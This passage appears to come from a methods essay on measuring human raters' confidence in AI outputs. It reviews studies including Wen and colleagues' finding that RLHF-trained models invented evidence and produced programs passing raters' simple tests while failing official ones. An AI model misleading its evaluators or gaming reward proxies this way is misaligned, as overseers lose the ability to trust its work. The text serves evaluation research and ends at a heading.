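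Prizes can also distort reported confidence. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) promised some participants 20 German marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group, without saying how they would measure it. The prize didn't make answers more accurate, but it raised overconfidence by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The increase came from participants who hadn't been warned about overconfidence. Those who had been warned may have guessed that the prize was for avoiding it. Even under a proper scoring rule, a single prize for the best score rewards gambling, because a cautious rater will seldom come first.

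The champagne had a small effect, but an experimenter who pays two groups differently could mistake a similar effect of payment for an effect of the outputs. The payment scheme therefore needs checking in any study that relies on confidence, including that of Wen and colleagues.

### How noise imitates overconfidence

Honest confidence reports still contain random error. Someone who feels about 70% sure may write 60% one time and 80% another. Such errors can look like a systematic failure of judgment.

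Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time on every kind of output, and reports a confidence of 90% or 50% at random. Judgments at both confidence levels are right 70% of the time, so those marked 90% look 20 points overconfident and those marked 50% look 20 points underconfident. The average confidence is 70%, which matches the rater's accuracy. In 100 judgments, the experimenter will still find about 15 errors made with 90% confidence, even though no output misled the rater.

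Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, explained how random error can produce two seemingly contradictory results. People had seemed underconfident in studies that sorted their judgments by the true probability, but overconfident in studies that sorted them by stated confidence. Sorting by stated confidence puts many reports that are too high by chance into the top group, so that group's accuracy falls below its stated confidence.

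The ends of the scale also distort reported confidence, because a rater who is certain can err only downward, and one who is guessing on a half-range scale can err only upward. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) estimated from almost 40,000 responses that error in using the scale would by itself make people look about 6 points overconfident on questions they got right half the time, and 6 points underconfident on questions they always got right.

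Experiments on misleading outputs are especially prone to this problem because they focus on items that people get wrong. If raters accept 60% of a set of wrong outputs, their accuracy on that set is 40%. On a half-range scale, nobody can report less than 50% confidence, so the raters will look at least 10 points overconfident even if they all admit to guessing.

Choosing items after seeing the results can make raters look more overconfident than they are. Suppose people are 75% confident on two sets of questions and would be right 75% of the time on both in the long run. If luck gives them 70% on one set and 80% on the other, they look overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second. Juslin and colleagues point out that accuracy enters the overconfidence score directly, so any chance fall in accuracy appears as overconfidence. A researcher who selects the outputs with the worst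 results and then reports that raters were overconfident about them has partly selected for bad luck.

Asking the same raters to report their confidence a second time can show how much of it is noise. The experimenter groups judgments by the first report and averages the second reports within each group. In the example of the rater who chooses at random, the judgments first marked 90% would average 70% the second time, which matches their accuracy. If the second reports stay near 90%, the overconfidence is real. As with repeated verdicts, the check works best when raters no longer remember their first answer.

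Averaging over raters is simpler and removes most random error, unless the confidence reports are close to the ends of the scale. Random error can't explain why 50 people give one wrong output an average confidence of 85% and another an average of 50%.

### Tricky questions

Even stable overconfidence may come from the choice of items. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people answer many questions by relying on a cue that usually works, and that their confidence reflects how often it works. For example, people asked which of two West German cities was larger could choose the one with a team in the top soccer league. When only one city had such a team, it was the larger one in 91% of pairs.

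In 1,000 of these pairs, the cue gives the right answer for 910, so people who rely on it are right to be 91% confident. On a test with all 90 exceptions and only 90 ordinary pairs, the same people using the same cue would still be 91% confident but right only half the time, so they would look 41 points overconfident.

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the idea with 80 students. One set of questions consisted of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked about every possible pair:

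| | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

When students said they were 100% certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the selected general-knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on random pairs of cities. The overconfidence returned when Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, so the topic didn't cause it.

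After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. For the selected set, these estimates were too low by only about one question on average. People can therefore be too sure of each answer and still have a good idea of how many are wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that students judge single answers by what they know about the topic, but judge their total by how such tests usually go. Asking raters for both their confidence in each answer and an estimate of how many they got right would show whether those who confidently accept wrong outputs also expect to have made many mistakes.

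Peter Juslin made the same argument about item selection in work from 1994. According to Koriat, participants in Juslin's study got 62.8% of informally selected questions right, compared with 76.2% of representative ones. Griffin and Tversky objected that the representative questions were simply easier, and that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions regardless of how they are chosen.

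Juslin and colleagues tested this objection in their review of 130 sets of two-option questions. Average confidence was 73% for both selected and representative sets, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the representative ones. Overconfidence was 9 points for selected sets and 1 point for representative sets. Among hard sets matched for accuracy, it was 10 points for selected sets and 5 for representative ones. Difficulty accounts for part of the gap, but how researchers choose the questions still seems to matter. The sets came from studies that differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not an experiment.

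The same problem can arise with AI outputs. Suppose 91% of a model's answers with quotations are correct, and raters have learned this. If an experimenter then collects equal numbers of correct and wrong answers with quotations, raters who are 91% confident in each one will look badly overconfident. The quotations may well have misled them about the wrong answers, but the size of their overconfidence depends on the experimenter's choice of items, so it doesn't show that they trust quotations too much in ordinary use.

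### When confidence follows the popular answer

Raters can also be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, even without an output that misleads them. Koriat (2008, *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*) asked 41 students 105 two-option general-knowledge questions, some chosen to be misleading. A clear majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13. On those 13, average confidence was 69.2%, but only 22.9% of the answers were right.

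Koriat then compared the 13 questions with 13 others on which a similar majority had been right. On the questions that most people got right, students were 15.8 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On the questions that most people got wrong, they were 4.8 points more confident in their wrong answers. Students were thus more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. This pattern appeared in both the more knowledgeable half of the students and the less knowledgeable half.

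The students also chose the popular answer faster, so on the misleading questions wrong answers came more quickly than right ones. These students shared a misconception that came easily to mind, but an experimenter who saw only a fast, confident error might mistake it for careless clicking.

Koriat later assembled 16 experiments with the same crossover, on tasks such as comparing line lengths, remembering sentences and predicting other people's preferences. *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* found it in logical arguments too, which are closer to what raters of AI outputs judge. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on problems most people got right, and with lower accuracy on problems most people got wrong.

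Koriat proposes that people answer a question using considerations that come to mind, and feel confident when these agree. Because people draw on much the same considerations, an answer one person feels sure of tends to be the one most others choose. Asked whether Toronto or Venice is farther north, people may think of Canadian winters and Italian summers and confidently but wrongly choose Toronto.

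When most raters confidently accept a set of wrong outputs, the questions may therefore be the cause. Confidence also adds less evidence to agreement than it seems to, since both can come from considerations the raters share. Relying on confidence can even make group decisions worse. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015), adopting the answer of the more confident member of a pair improved accuracy on questions that most people got right, but reduced it on questions that most got wrong.

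### Comparing confidence with and without the persuasive content

Experimenters can use the same randomized comparison for confidence as for acceptance rates, with a control group that sees the wrong answer without its argument. Popular misconceptions and tricky questions affect both groups equally, so they can't explain a difference between them. Here is an invented example in which raters also give a probability before they see anything but the question and the possible answers:

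| | Before | After the answer alone | After the answer with its argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 45% | 53% | 72% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 68% | 87% |

Seeing that an AI system chose an answer raises confidence by 8 points, an increase that measures trust in the source. The argument adds another 19 points. Without the control group, the experimenter might have attributed all 27 points to the argument.

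The arguments also raise confidence in correct answers by 19 points, so raters distinguish correct from wrong answers as well as they did before. But something in the output still made raters believe wrong answers more, and some raters will have accepted wrong answers they would otherwise have doubted.

Average confidence must include everyone in each group, not only the raters who accepted the wrong answer, because the argument changes who accepts it. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters in the control group accept the answer with 85% confidence, and the other 70 give it a probability of 30%. In the other group, the argument raises 30 such doubters to 70%. The average over all raters rises from 46.5% to 58.5%, but the average among those who accept falls from 85% to 77.5%. A researcher who looked only at those who accepted would wrongly conclude that the argument had made people less confident.

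Careless raters make the effect look smaller, as they do with acceptance rates. If a fifth of the raters in both groups click 100% whatever they see, the 19-point difference shrinks to about 15 points.

Comparing raters with themselves, before and after, removes differences in how people use the scale, which can badly distort a pooled plot. Suppose one rater always says 80% and is right 60% of the time, while another always says 60% and is right 80% of the time. In the combined data, people would seem less accurate when they feel more confident, though neither rater's confidence ever changed. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, warn that pooling can confuse the effects of different variables in this way, and recommend mixed-effects models instead. A before-and-after comparison still needs the control group,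 because raters may become more confident simply from spending longer on a question.

### Measures of metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists use the term *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well people's confidence separates their right judgments from their wrong ones. They call a general tendency to report high confidence *metacognitive bias*. This distinction resembles the one between sensitivity and acceptance threshold, but it applies to people's judgments about their own verdicts.

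According to the guide *How to measure metacognition*, a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes how confident raters generally are with how well they can tell when they are right. A modest person who reports low confidence every time will show no correlation, even if they have a good sense of their own accuracy. The correlation also depends on the task, because raters who are purely guessing can't know which of their guesses are right, however self-aware they are.

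The guide recommends a measure called *meta-d′*, which puts metacognitive sensitivity on the same scale as d′. It is calculated in three steps:

1. Calculate the rater's d′ from the verdicts.
2. Compare how often the rater reports each level of confidence when right and when wrong.
3. Find the d′ that would produce this pattern in an ideal rater, whose confidence uses all the information behind the verdict. This value is meta-d′.

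If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the rater's confidence is as informative as it could be. If the ratio is 0.7, the rater has lost 30% of the available information between the verdict and the confidence report.

A low meta-d′ doesn't show whether a rater was misled or careless. A careless rater who reports confidence at random will have a meta-d′ near zero, but a careful rater who is misled by some outputs will be confident in those errors, which also lowers meta-d′. Random reports could produce higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones only by chance. However, the students Koriat tested showed this pattern without reading any AI outputs, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the outputs misled the raters.

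The measure also assumes that items are about equally difficult and that the impressions they make follow bell curves of equal width. A mixture of obvious and convincing errors violates both assumptions.

Measuring metacognition also has practical problems. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from two-choice tasks. They included meta-d′, its ratio to d′, and the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers. All of them detected deliberate damage to the confidence data, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were tested again. When Rahnev altered the confidence reports in 2% of trials, estimates from 50 trials fell by only about a third of their normal variation. The fall was as large as the normal variation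 only when each estimate used 400 trials, and few raters of long arguments or programs will judge that many.

Dividing by d′ does not reliably remove the influence of task performance. Simulations in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) showed that the ratio is free of this influence under only one of the six models of confidence tested. Under the others, a difference between two conditions may reflect how well people distinguish the items or where they set their thresholds. Persuasive outputs can change both, so a lower ratio in the group that read them would be hard to interpret. The difference in average confidence between that group and its control group is easier to measure and is a more direct way to separate misled raters from careless ones.

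### The pattern that counts as evidence

The best evidence from confidence ratings that an output misleads people is that raters who see a wrong answer with its persuasive content give it a higher average probability of being correct than raters who see the same answer without that content. The experimenter should randomly assign raters to the two groups, include all of them in the averages, and pay both groups under the same scoring rule, preferably a proper one. The two groups' ratings before exposure should be similar.

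Misled raters differ from careless ones in how their confidence responds to the content, not in how high it is. A misled rater may report 95% or 55% confidence, but would have reported less without the misleading argument.

Measuring confidence also detects an effect that doesn't change acceptance rates. Suppose a rater would be 55% confident in a wrong answer on its own, but 90% confident if it came with an invented quotation. The rater would accept the answer either way, so the acceptance rate would be the same. But at 55% they might check the source before relying on the answer, and at 90% they probably wouldn't.

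## How confident were raters when AI answers were wrong?

Few experiments compare the confidence of raters who saw a persuasive argument for an answer with that of raters who saw only the answer. Most researchers who record confidence do so for another purpose, such as testing debate or studying how people use AI advice. Their results still show that people were often sure of wrong answers, and some include enough detail to estimate how much of this was due to chance.

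### Confidence that grew during research

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-4 advised them by giving an answer and an argument for each question, and it was right on 36 of the 48. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

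For each question, participants used a slider to rate how probable they found each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The rules barred them from using AI tools for the research. Half of the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their search.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. From the first report to the last, confidence moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, by 0.72 on the log-odds scale. The published averages also allow an estimate of each movement. Let R be the average movement toward GPT-4's answer when it was right, and W the movement when it was wrong. Among participants without the research list, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average, and GPT-4 was right three-quarters of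 the time, so

0.75R − 0.25W = 1.17 and R − W = 0.72.

This gives R ≈ 1.98 and W ≈ 1.26. A participant who started at 50% and moved by these amounts would end up 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one. For participants with the research list, W is almost the same, at 1.25.

Trust in the adviser could account for most of the movement toward wrong answers. Someone who knows only that an adviser is right three times out of four should give its answer a probability of 75%, a movement of 1.10 in log-odds from an even start. But trust doesn't explain why research failed to bring confidence in the wrong answers back down.

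Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, as an explanation. Participants may have become surer of GPT-4's answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. One Lojban question offered two translations that differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's argument began by explaining the opening phrase, which was the same in both. A participant could look up that phrase, find that GPT-4 had explained it correctly, and feel reassured without learning anything about which translation was right.

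The evidence online may also have favored the wrong answers, in which case people might have moved toward them without an adviser. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and got 73% right, compared with 74% and 73% in the two main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone with an adviser, and two scored 50% and 58%. The adviser seems to have made people's results more alike without improving them. But the experimenters recruited these ten separately, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

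The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose during the research. The bonus depended only on which answer they favored, so it did not discourage overconfidence.

Random slider errors would not move the average toward wrong answers, so noise can't explain this pattern. The pattern is consistent with raters being misled, but doesn't prove they were, because no rater saw GPT-4's answers without the arguments.

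### What participants' reasons reveal

A preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives a better view of why people accepted or rejected what a model told them. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had given a wrong answer to one of the four when the experimenters asked it directly. On that question, 72 people still reached the right answer. The researchers read these 72 conversations, along with the participants' notes on their reasoning:

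| How the participant reached the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Drew out contradictions, or pieced the answer together from several replies | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
| Learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Apparently meant to give the opposite answer | 4 |
| Already knew the answer, or asked an outside source | 2 |

Ten of these correct verdicts, the six guesses and four slips, look like luck. Luck should produce wrong verdicts about as often as right ones, so perhaps ten of the 120 people who gave wrong verdicts also guessed or slipped. The number could be higher if people who learned nothing tended to side with the model. Even so, noise would account for only a small part of the 120.

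The experimenters also showed a random half of the participants a model-written argument for each answer before the conversation. These participants moved less toward the model's original answer (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others) and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Both groups used the same model, so trust in the source can't easily explain the difference. Participants' confidence evidently depended partly on which arguments they had read.

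### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Recchia and colleagues' participants could express doubt only by leaving the slider near the middle. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle. They chose details that online texts seldom mention, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually invent an answer.

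In the first experiment (1a), participants in the AI group could query the model live. In the next three, they could ask to see one of three stored replies to each question. In the last experiment, a stored reply appeared automatically. Some participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while answering "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
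|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payments | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payments | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payments | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 2 without payments, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% when AI was available. Of this 34-point rise, 16 points correspond to the fall in "I don't know" and 18 to the fall in right answers. The AI therefore led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would otherwise have answered with "I don't know".

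Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 after each question. Without payments, average confidence was 30 in the group without AI and 76 in the group with AI. With payments, the averages were 38 and 74.

These averages combine right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", but we can still use them to set limits on confidence in the wrong answers alone. In the unpaid AI group, 10% of responses were right and about 1% were "I don't know". Even if participants had reported full confidence in all of these, their confidence in wrong answers must have averaged at least about 73. In the unpaid group without AI, 55% of responses were wrong. Even if participants had reported zero confidence in everything else, their confidence in wrong answers can't have averaged more than 54. Unpaid participants were therefore surer of their wrong answers, on average, when they had AI.

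The size of the overconfidence is less informative than the comparison between the groups. Without AI, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were right, while with AI, average confidence was 76 and 10% were right. But the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong, and participants had no way of knowing this. Confidence of 76 would be reasonable if the AI were right three times out of four. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, because both answered the same questions.

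Some of the stored replies were correct under the researchers' answer key. One gives the turtle's color as green, which the key accepts, and another gives a team's uniform as white with blue trim, where the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every reply would therefore be right 6% to 11% of the time, about as often as the unpaid AI groups in experiments 2 to 4 (7% to 11%).

Payments reduced this reliance. Participants asked for the AI's reply less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and answered more questions correctly. In experiments 3 and 4 they also said "I don't know" somewhat more often, though still far less than people without AI. Yet their average confidence in experiment 2 hardly changed (74 instead of 76), so an experimenter who used confidence to judge whether payments made people more careful would have seen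 almost no improvement.

Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so noise can't explain the difference between the groups. The AI's replies caused both the extra errors and the extra confidence. The experiments don't show which part of a reply was responsible, because the comparison group saw no reply. In one reply, the AI said that a film character wore her hair in "finger waves" and added that the style was popular in the 1930s, when the film is set. The added detail may have persuaded people, or they may have accepted "finger waves" simply because an AI tool had suggested it. Showing a third group only the words "finger waves" would separate these two explanations.

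### One adviser or two

Marcoccia and colleagues' participants received no feedback on their answers. Michael and colleagues had already found overconfidence in 2023 among raters with much better preparation. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and raters, included 12 members of a university debate team. Raters learned the right answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

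score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it punishes near-certainty in a wrong answer much more severely. Ignoring the small deduction for extra rounds, a rater scores −1.3 for giving the wrong answer a probability of 60%, −3.3 for 90%, and −6.6 for 99%.

With human debaters, raters chose the right answer 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. In debates, their probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well overall, but they were too sure when they reported high confidence. Feedback and a strong penalty had not eliminated this overconfidence.

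The researchers also examined why raters went wrong. In 33% of mistaken debate verdicts, the rater had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, which looks more like haste than being misled. In consultancies, the researchers attributed 52% of errors to advisers who had obscured the relevant evidence, which is consistent with raters being misled. These explanations are the researchers' own readings of the transcripts, and the study had no comparison condition to test them.

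*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured raters' confidence before and after they heard the advisers. The 68 raters all had firm views on COVID-19. Half shared the scientific consensus and half were skeptical of it. They judged factual claims about the disease as true or false in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

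In consultancies, the experimenters chose the adviser's side at random, which makes it possible to see what a wrong adviser did to raters who had started out right:

| Rater's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 10% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 51% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 25% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 81% |

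Among raters whose first answer was correct, 10% ended up wrong when the adviser supported that answer, and 51% did when the adviser opposed it. Slips and second thoughts probably explain most of the 10%, since the adviser had not argued for the wrong answer. Noise alone would not depend on which side the adviser took, so it can't explain the difference of about 40 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from the adviser's support reassuring people who would otherwise have wavered.

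In the same data, raters already held the adviser's position before the consultancy in 62% of the sessions where that position was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards, they held it in 84% and 63%. Listening to one adviser made raters much readier to accept its position (the acceptance threshold, c, fell from about 0 to −0.66) but hardly better at telling whether it was right (sensitivity, measured by pooled d′, rose from 0.58 to 0.67).

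Raters' probability estimates were also more accurate in debates, with a final Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 in consultancies (lower is better). Raters in consultancies would have scored better by reporting 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25. Raters were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

Rahman and colleagues also compared raters' confidence before and after each session, counting it as positive when the rater was right and negative when the rater was wrong. In debates, this score rose by about 15 points for both mainstream and skeptical raters. In consultancies, it fell by 12.6 points for mainstream raters, and the change for skeptical raters was too uncertain to interpret.

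However, even in debates, confidence rose by 9.9% among raters with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after. In consultancies, it rose by 20.0%. Carro and colleagues also found that consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy.

An opponent therefore seems to limit how much an unsound argument can sway raters. This may be partly because trust in AI can't favor either side of a debate and partly because raters hear the opposing argument, but the experiment has no condition that separates the two effects.

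### Can confident verdicts after a debate be trusted?

Two experiments from 2026 give opposite answers. Liu and colleagues, who planted rhetorical techniques in debates about detective stories, found that their most confident raters were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues, whose debates concerned real technologies, found that accuracy rose with confidence:

| | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
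|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 369 | About 217 |
| "Highly confident" means | 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale | 85 or more out of 100 |
| Highly confident verdicts | 107 (29%) | About 60 (28%) |
| All verdicts right | 52% | 61% |
| Highly confident verdicts right | Under 50% | 75% |

The counts for Carro and colleagues are inferred from their percentages. These counts combine the verdicts of people who judged a debate alone with the pre-discussion verdicts of people who later discussed it in a group.

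Small samples explain only part of the contrast. With 107 raters, an accuracy just under 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so Liu and colleagues' confident raters may have been no worse than everyone else. Their result shows only that confidence was uninformative. But Carro and colleagues' 60 verdicts, with an accuracy of 75%, have a margin of about 11 points, and the two ranges don't overlap. Their confident raters were about 19 points more accurate than the rest, while Liu and colleagues' were slightly less accurate. This difference between the studies is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat every verdict as independent.

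A second possible explanation is that the planted rhetoric weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. The true and false sides used the techniques equally often, so if a technique made raters more confident in the side using it, it would have raised confidence in wrong verdicts as often as in right ones. Some evidence supports this. For each additional point of confidence, the odds that a rater had chosen the manipulated side were 19% higher, though the 95% interval runs from no increase to 42%. The best check would be whether confidence predicted accuracy in the plain debates, but only 21 of the highly confident raters had read one.

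The choice of stories may matter more than the rhetoric. For each story, Liu and colleagues had the false side accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Among the 242 raters whose written explanations they coded, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, where most raters preferred the wrong suspect.

Koriat found that confidence follows the popular answer, so confident raters should tend to be right on stories that most people get right and wrong on stories that most people get wrong. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on an easy story and 20% of the time on a misleading one. With equal numbers of confident raters on each story, they are right half the time overall, even though confidence strongly predicts the verdict on both. Liu and colleagues released their raters' responses, so anyone can test this by plotting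 confidence separately for each story.

Carro and colleagues did not plant rhetoric, and their raters judged statements about the real world. A rater who knew about supersonic aircraft could be confident and right, while no one could use outside knowledge to judge an invented theft. Mislabeled statements probably don't explain the link between confidence and accuracy, since random labeling errors would weaken it.

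The two results are therefore compatible. High confidence is a useful sign that raters are right when they have some independent grasp of the facts, but a poor one when most people find the wrong answer tempting, as with misleading outputs.

### Using confidence to find misled raters

Even Carro and colleagues' favorable result gives only modest practical help. Their percentages imply roughly these counts:

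| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 85 or more | 45 | 15 |
| Confidence below 85 | 88 | 69 |

If a developer asked for a second opinion on every verdict with reported confidence below 85, they would re-check 157 of the 217 verdicts (72%) and reach 69 of the 84 errors (82%). Re-checking the same number at random would reach about 72% of the errors, so selecting by confidence adds only 10 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, selecting by confidence would have been no better than selecting at random.

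The rule also approves the 15 confident errors, which matter most here because a persuasive output is more likely to have contributed to them. It sends only guesses and doubtful verdicts for review. Lowering the threshold saves work but approves more confident errors. Raising it catches some of them, but as the threshold rises, the developer eventually has to re-check nearly every verdict.

A developer who wants to find misled raters therefore also needs to re-check a random sample of the confident verdicts. About 50 are enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 50%. If confident verdicts are no more accurate than doubtful ones, the developer can't safely use confidence to decide which verdicts to leave unreviewed on that task.

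The developer still needs a comparison group to learn whether the outputs caused the confident errors. Raters in that group could answer the same questions without seeing the output, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, or after hearing the adviser argue for the opposite answer, as in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies.

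## Does the best-known study of misled raters hold up?

Wen and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the Belphins example, came closer than most to the comparison the counterfactual test requires. They compared how raters judged the same wrong answers when a model defended them before and after RLHF. Raters accepted far more of the answers after RLHF, and the researchers concluded that standard training can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and disputed that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

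The study makes three claims that need different evidence: that its outputs misled its raters, that RLHF caused this, and that ordinary RLHF would do the same. The critique concerns the models' training, so it has little bearing on whether the outputs misled the raters.

### The experiment

The study had two tasks:

| | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| What raters received | A story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer and argument | A programming problem and the model's program |
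| Gold label | The verdict of three to five people with no time limit | Correct if the program passes every official unit test, 34 on average |
| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| How raters could check | Search the story | Write tests and run the program |

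The original reading questions had four options. Wen and colleagues kept two, the right answer and the wrong one that had received the most votes, so every question included a tempting error.

For both tasks, the researchers started with a small language model they had trained to imitate human-written or reference work. They then trained the model for the reading task further in two separate ways. One used a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate research. The other used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

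For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. The correlation between this substitute and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human raters and above the 0.49 between the raters and the full set of tests.

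For each comparison, raters judged outputs from both models on 250 questions. The models were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, on 200 of these, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers assigned questions at random, never gave anyone the same question twice, and did not tell raters which model had produced an output.

### The same wrong answer with a better argument

Raters accepted wrong outputs much more often after training:

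| | Change in approval, all outputs | Rater error rate, all outputs | False-positive rate, questions both models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first of these false-positive results, the approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, which made approval 59% more likely. Gizmodo misreported this as people being "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer.

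The comparison on the reading task is much stronger when the false-positive rate is calculated only on questions that both models got wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so both models must have chosen the same wrong one. The question, answer, gold label and time limit are then identical, and only the argument differs. A mistaken gold label can't explain the gap, because it would apply equally to both models.

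The comparison is less exact for programs, since two wrong programs can fail in different ways. One may fail on every input and the other only on rare ones.

The increases are also too large to be explained by which outputs the raters saw by chance. The balanced sample contains about 100 questions that both models got wrong. If each output received one verdict, the two increases for reading are about 3.5 times their standard errors, and the increase for programs is about 2.7 times its standard error.

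The reading result doesn't show how many people the new arguments persuaded, because the old arguments were often bad enough to put people off. One of them began by defending answer A and ended by supporting B, and the rater complained that it argued for both. Others cited evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model also invented evidence, but raters found its inventions more convincing. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from removing blunders that had made wrong answers easy to spot.

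The wrong programs seem to have fooled raters in a different way. After training, some of them passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check separately) and more complicated logic, so raters had to rely more on testing.

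These raters accepted a wrong program because it worked on the simple inputs they tried, which are similar to those used to reward the model. They still fit the definition of misled, but since no argument persuaded them, the remedy would be better tests rather than greater resistance to rhetoric.

### Did raters become more lenient?

To check whether raters simply became readier to accept everything, we need the rate at which they accepted correct outputs. Wen and colleagues emphasize other measures, but we can work out how this rate changed. Accepted wrong outputs count toward both the approval rate and the error rate, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

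approval − error = correctness × (2 × TPR − 1),

where correctness is the share of outputs that are right and TPR is the share of right outputs that raters accept. The reported changes give:

| | Change in approval | Change in error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | −9.6 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

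Training barely changed correctness in any of the three cases. For programs, raters therefore accepted correct outputs about as often as before, but their acceptance of wrong ones rose by 18 points. They had become worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones rather than more lenient overall.

The reading models were right about half the time. With the general reward, acceptance of correct answers rose by only 2 or 3 points, far less than acceptance of wrong answers.

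With the task-specific reward, acceptance of correct answers fell by about 9 points. Raters misjudged 58.5% of outputs, more than if they had flipped coins. If the false-positive rate of 65.1% also holds for the remaining wrong answers, raters accepted only about 48% of the correct ones. Content-blind noise cannot make raters accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. This reversal is less certain than the rise in false positives, because an error rate of 58.5% is only two or three standard errors above 50%.

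### The checks against noise

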